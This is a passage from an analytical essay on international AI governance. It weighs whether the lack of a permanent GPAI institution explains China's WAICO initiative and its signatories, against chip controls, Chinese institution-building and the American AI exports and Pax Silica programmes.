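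Some countries may also have stayed out of GPAI by choice. It accepts applications at any time, and almost any government could afford the fee. New members need the consent of every existing member, which probably rules out China, Russia and Iran. Lesotho or Zambia might have been admitted but may have seen little reason to apply.

Serbia fits neither claim. It chaired GPAI's Belgrade meeting in December 2024, five months after GPAI had moved into the OECD. It had an equal vote in GPAI and a permanent secretariat to prepare the work, but it still signed the WAICO agreement 19 months after the meeting. Its close ties with China are a more likely explanation than anything GPAI lacked.

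Brazil is the only named signatory on all three lists. It could sign in Shanghai without leaving GPAI, and belonging to both lets it seek training and technology from more than one side. That is a reason to join a new organisation even if the old ones work well.

India had as much access to the Western-led efforts as any developing country. It was a founding member of GPAI and hosted an AI summit. It sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign, which India's World attributes to worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to the state of India-China relations. Indian companies still use Chinese AI models to save money. India's decision not to sign seems to reflect its view of China and to have little to do with GPAI's legal form.

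**Saudi Arabia** joined GPAI in early 2026 and is not among the named WAICO signatories. It also hosts the Digital Cooperation Organization, a treaty-based body that has promoted the digital economy from Riyadh since 2020. According to Ajel News' *Digital Cooperation Organization expands with new member states*, the organisation's council has approved eight more countries, which would bring its membership to 24 once they ratify the charter. Three of the eight, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Zambia, have also signed the WAICO agreement.

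The Riyadh organisation covers digital policy in general, so it is only a rough comparison. But it had a charter and a headquarters six years before the signing in Shanghai, and three governments signed up to both. Countries with few resources often join any organisation that might bring them money or expertise.

### Timing and China's own reasons

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, twelve days before the G7 issued the Hiroshima code and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Xi therefore can't have been reacting to either one's failure to create a standing institution. He may have wanted to publish China's principles before the British summit, which would make the initiative a response to Western activity.

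The proposal of July 2025 is a better test of the missing-institution claim than the 2023 initiative, which created no organisation. By July 2025 the summits had had three hosts and still had no office, which fits the claim. But GPAI had already been part of the OECD for a year and was more secure than at any time since its launch. If GPAI's weakness had prompted a rival, the proposal would probably have come in early 2024, when GPAI's hosting arrangement was about to run out.

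Chip controls are a more plausible cause. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, and Xi criticised the practice in his 2026 speech, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Being cut off from this technology gives China a reason to seek partners and customers elsewhere.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to India's World. That came too late to explain China's proposal, but it may have helped persuade some governments in the weeks before the signing, because it showed they could lose access to American models at short notice.

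China was also left out of the network of AI safety institutes, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the sessions in San Francisco in November 2024, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* recounts. The exclusion is clear, but it is a poor explanation for WAICO, whose planned programme includes no model testing.

China also has a habit of founding organisations. It proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013 and opened it in Beijing in January 2016, although the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank already had treaties, thousands of employees and far more money than GPAI ever did. China objected to its share of the votes and the slow pace of reform. SESEC cites a more recent case, the World Data Organization in Beijing, and describes WAICO as the product of years of Chinese work on an alternative to the existing rules.

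The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is probably the most damaging comparison for the claim that a missing institution caused the new ones, because China created the bank in a field that already had strong institutions. The United Kingdom, Germany and France all joined the bank, while no OECD member has signed the WAICO agreement.

*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, which uses development finance as one of its cases, explains why dissatisfied governments might pay to found a new institution when talks over reform are deadlocked. The expense shows that they are serious, which can later make both sides more willing to accommodate each other. However, there is no public record of China negotiating with GPAI's members over reform, so it is hard to identify such a deadlock here.

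China could also make a more attractive offer in 2026 than in 2023. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead on AI governance would have little traction without models that people around the world want to use. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million. Downloads are a crude measure because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but the gap is very large.

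American policy also created an opening. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, thinks China wants to show leadership while the United States retreats from international rule-making on AI and cybersecurity. He is describing the absence of a government rather than an institution, and a permanent GPAI could have lost American support too.

The signatories will still get only modest benefits. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. If all went to the 37 signatories other than China, each would receive about 27 a year. That might matter in Lesotho or Dominica but would make little difference in Indonesia or Brazil. For larger countries, access to models and good relations with China are probably worth more.

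### Would a permanent GPAI have made a difference?

If GPAI had started in 2020 with a treaty, its own staff and compulsory dues, China would almost certainly still have stayed outside. The United States joined GPAI partly to counter China, and the members chose partners who accepted the OECD's principles. China might even have had more reason to build a competitor to a stronger organisation that excluded it.

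Morse and Keohane suggest one way a permanent body could have helped. They expect an existing institution to adapt so that it keeps its authority when dissatisfied governments have a credible alternative. The IEA, for example, seems to have become more positive about renewable energy after IRENA appeared. An institution may still fail to adapt because it doubts the threat or because a powerful member blocks the change.

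GPAI's members had little reason to take the threat seriously before July 2026, when the first countries committed to WAICO. Any member has also been able to block a decision since the merger, so the United States could have stopped a major concession to China.

GPAI could more easily have competed for countries like Kenya and Ethiopia by paying for training and computing power. Its old secretariat had at most EUR 1,566,000 a year. Spending all of that on 1,000 training places, the number China has promised each year, would have provided less than EUR 1,600 for each and left nothing for staff. A larger budget would have helped much more than a treaty. Compulsory dues might have provided that budget, and this is the most persuasive part of the missing-institution claim. But the members would still have had to spend the money on countries outside the partnership.

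### The American alternatives

Western governments responded to some of this demand. Japan set up the Friends Group, and GPAI cut its fee and gave members outside the OECD an equal say. The United States put most of its effort into technology exports and supply chains.

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's speech in Shanghai. The two plans came too close together for either to be a reply to the other. Under the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and federal agencies can help finance them. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan explained the aim at the New Delhi summit: "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

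Pax Silica, the supply-chain group, started in December 2025 with seven members: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, The Next Web reported, and 35 countries had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity in June. Kazakhstan appears to be the only named WAICO signatory in Pax Silica. India has joined the group, but Saudi Arabia has not.

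The State Department drafted a letter discouraging the 35 countries from joining "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was still unsent in August and named neither China nor WAICO, but it suggests that American officials saw the two sides as competing for the same countries.

For a government that mainly wants technology, the American programmes are a substitute for what China offers. They may be better for countries that can pay, since the leading American models are stronger and the packages include chips that China has trouble producing in large numbers. Poorer countries may find a free Chinese model and a training course more useful than a loan to buy American equipment.

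The American programmes offer much less to a country that wants a say in the rules. A buyer in the exports programme is only a customer, and Pax Silica is based on a political declaration that the United States wrote with close partners. Neither has a council in which Zambia could outvote a larger country, as it could in WAICO if the agreement works as written.
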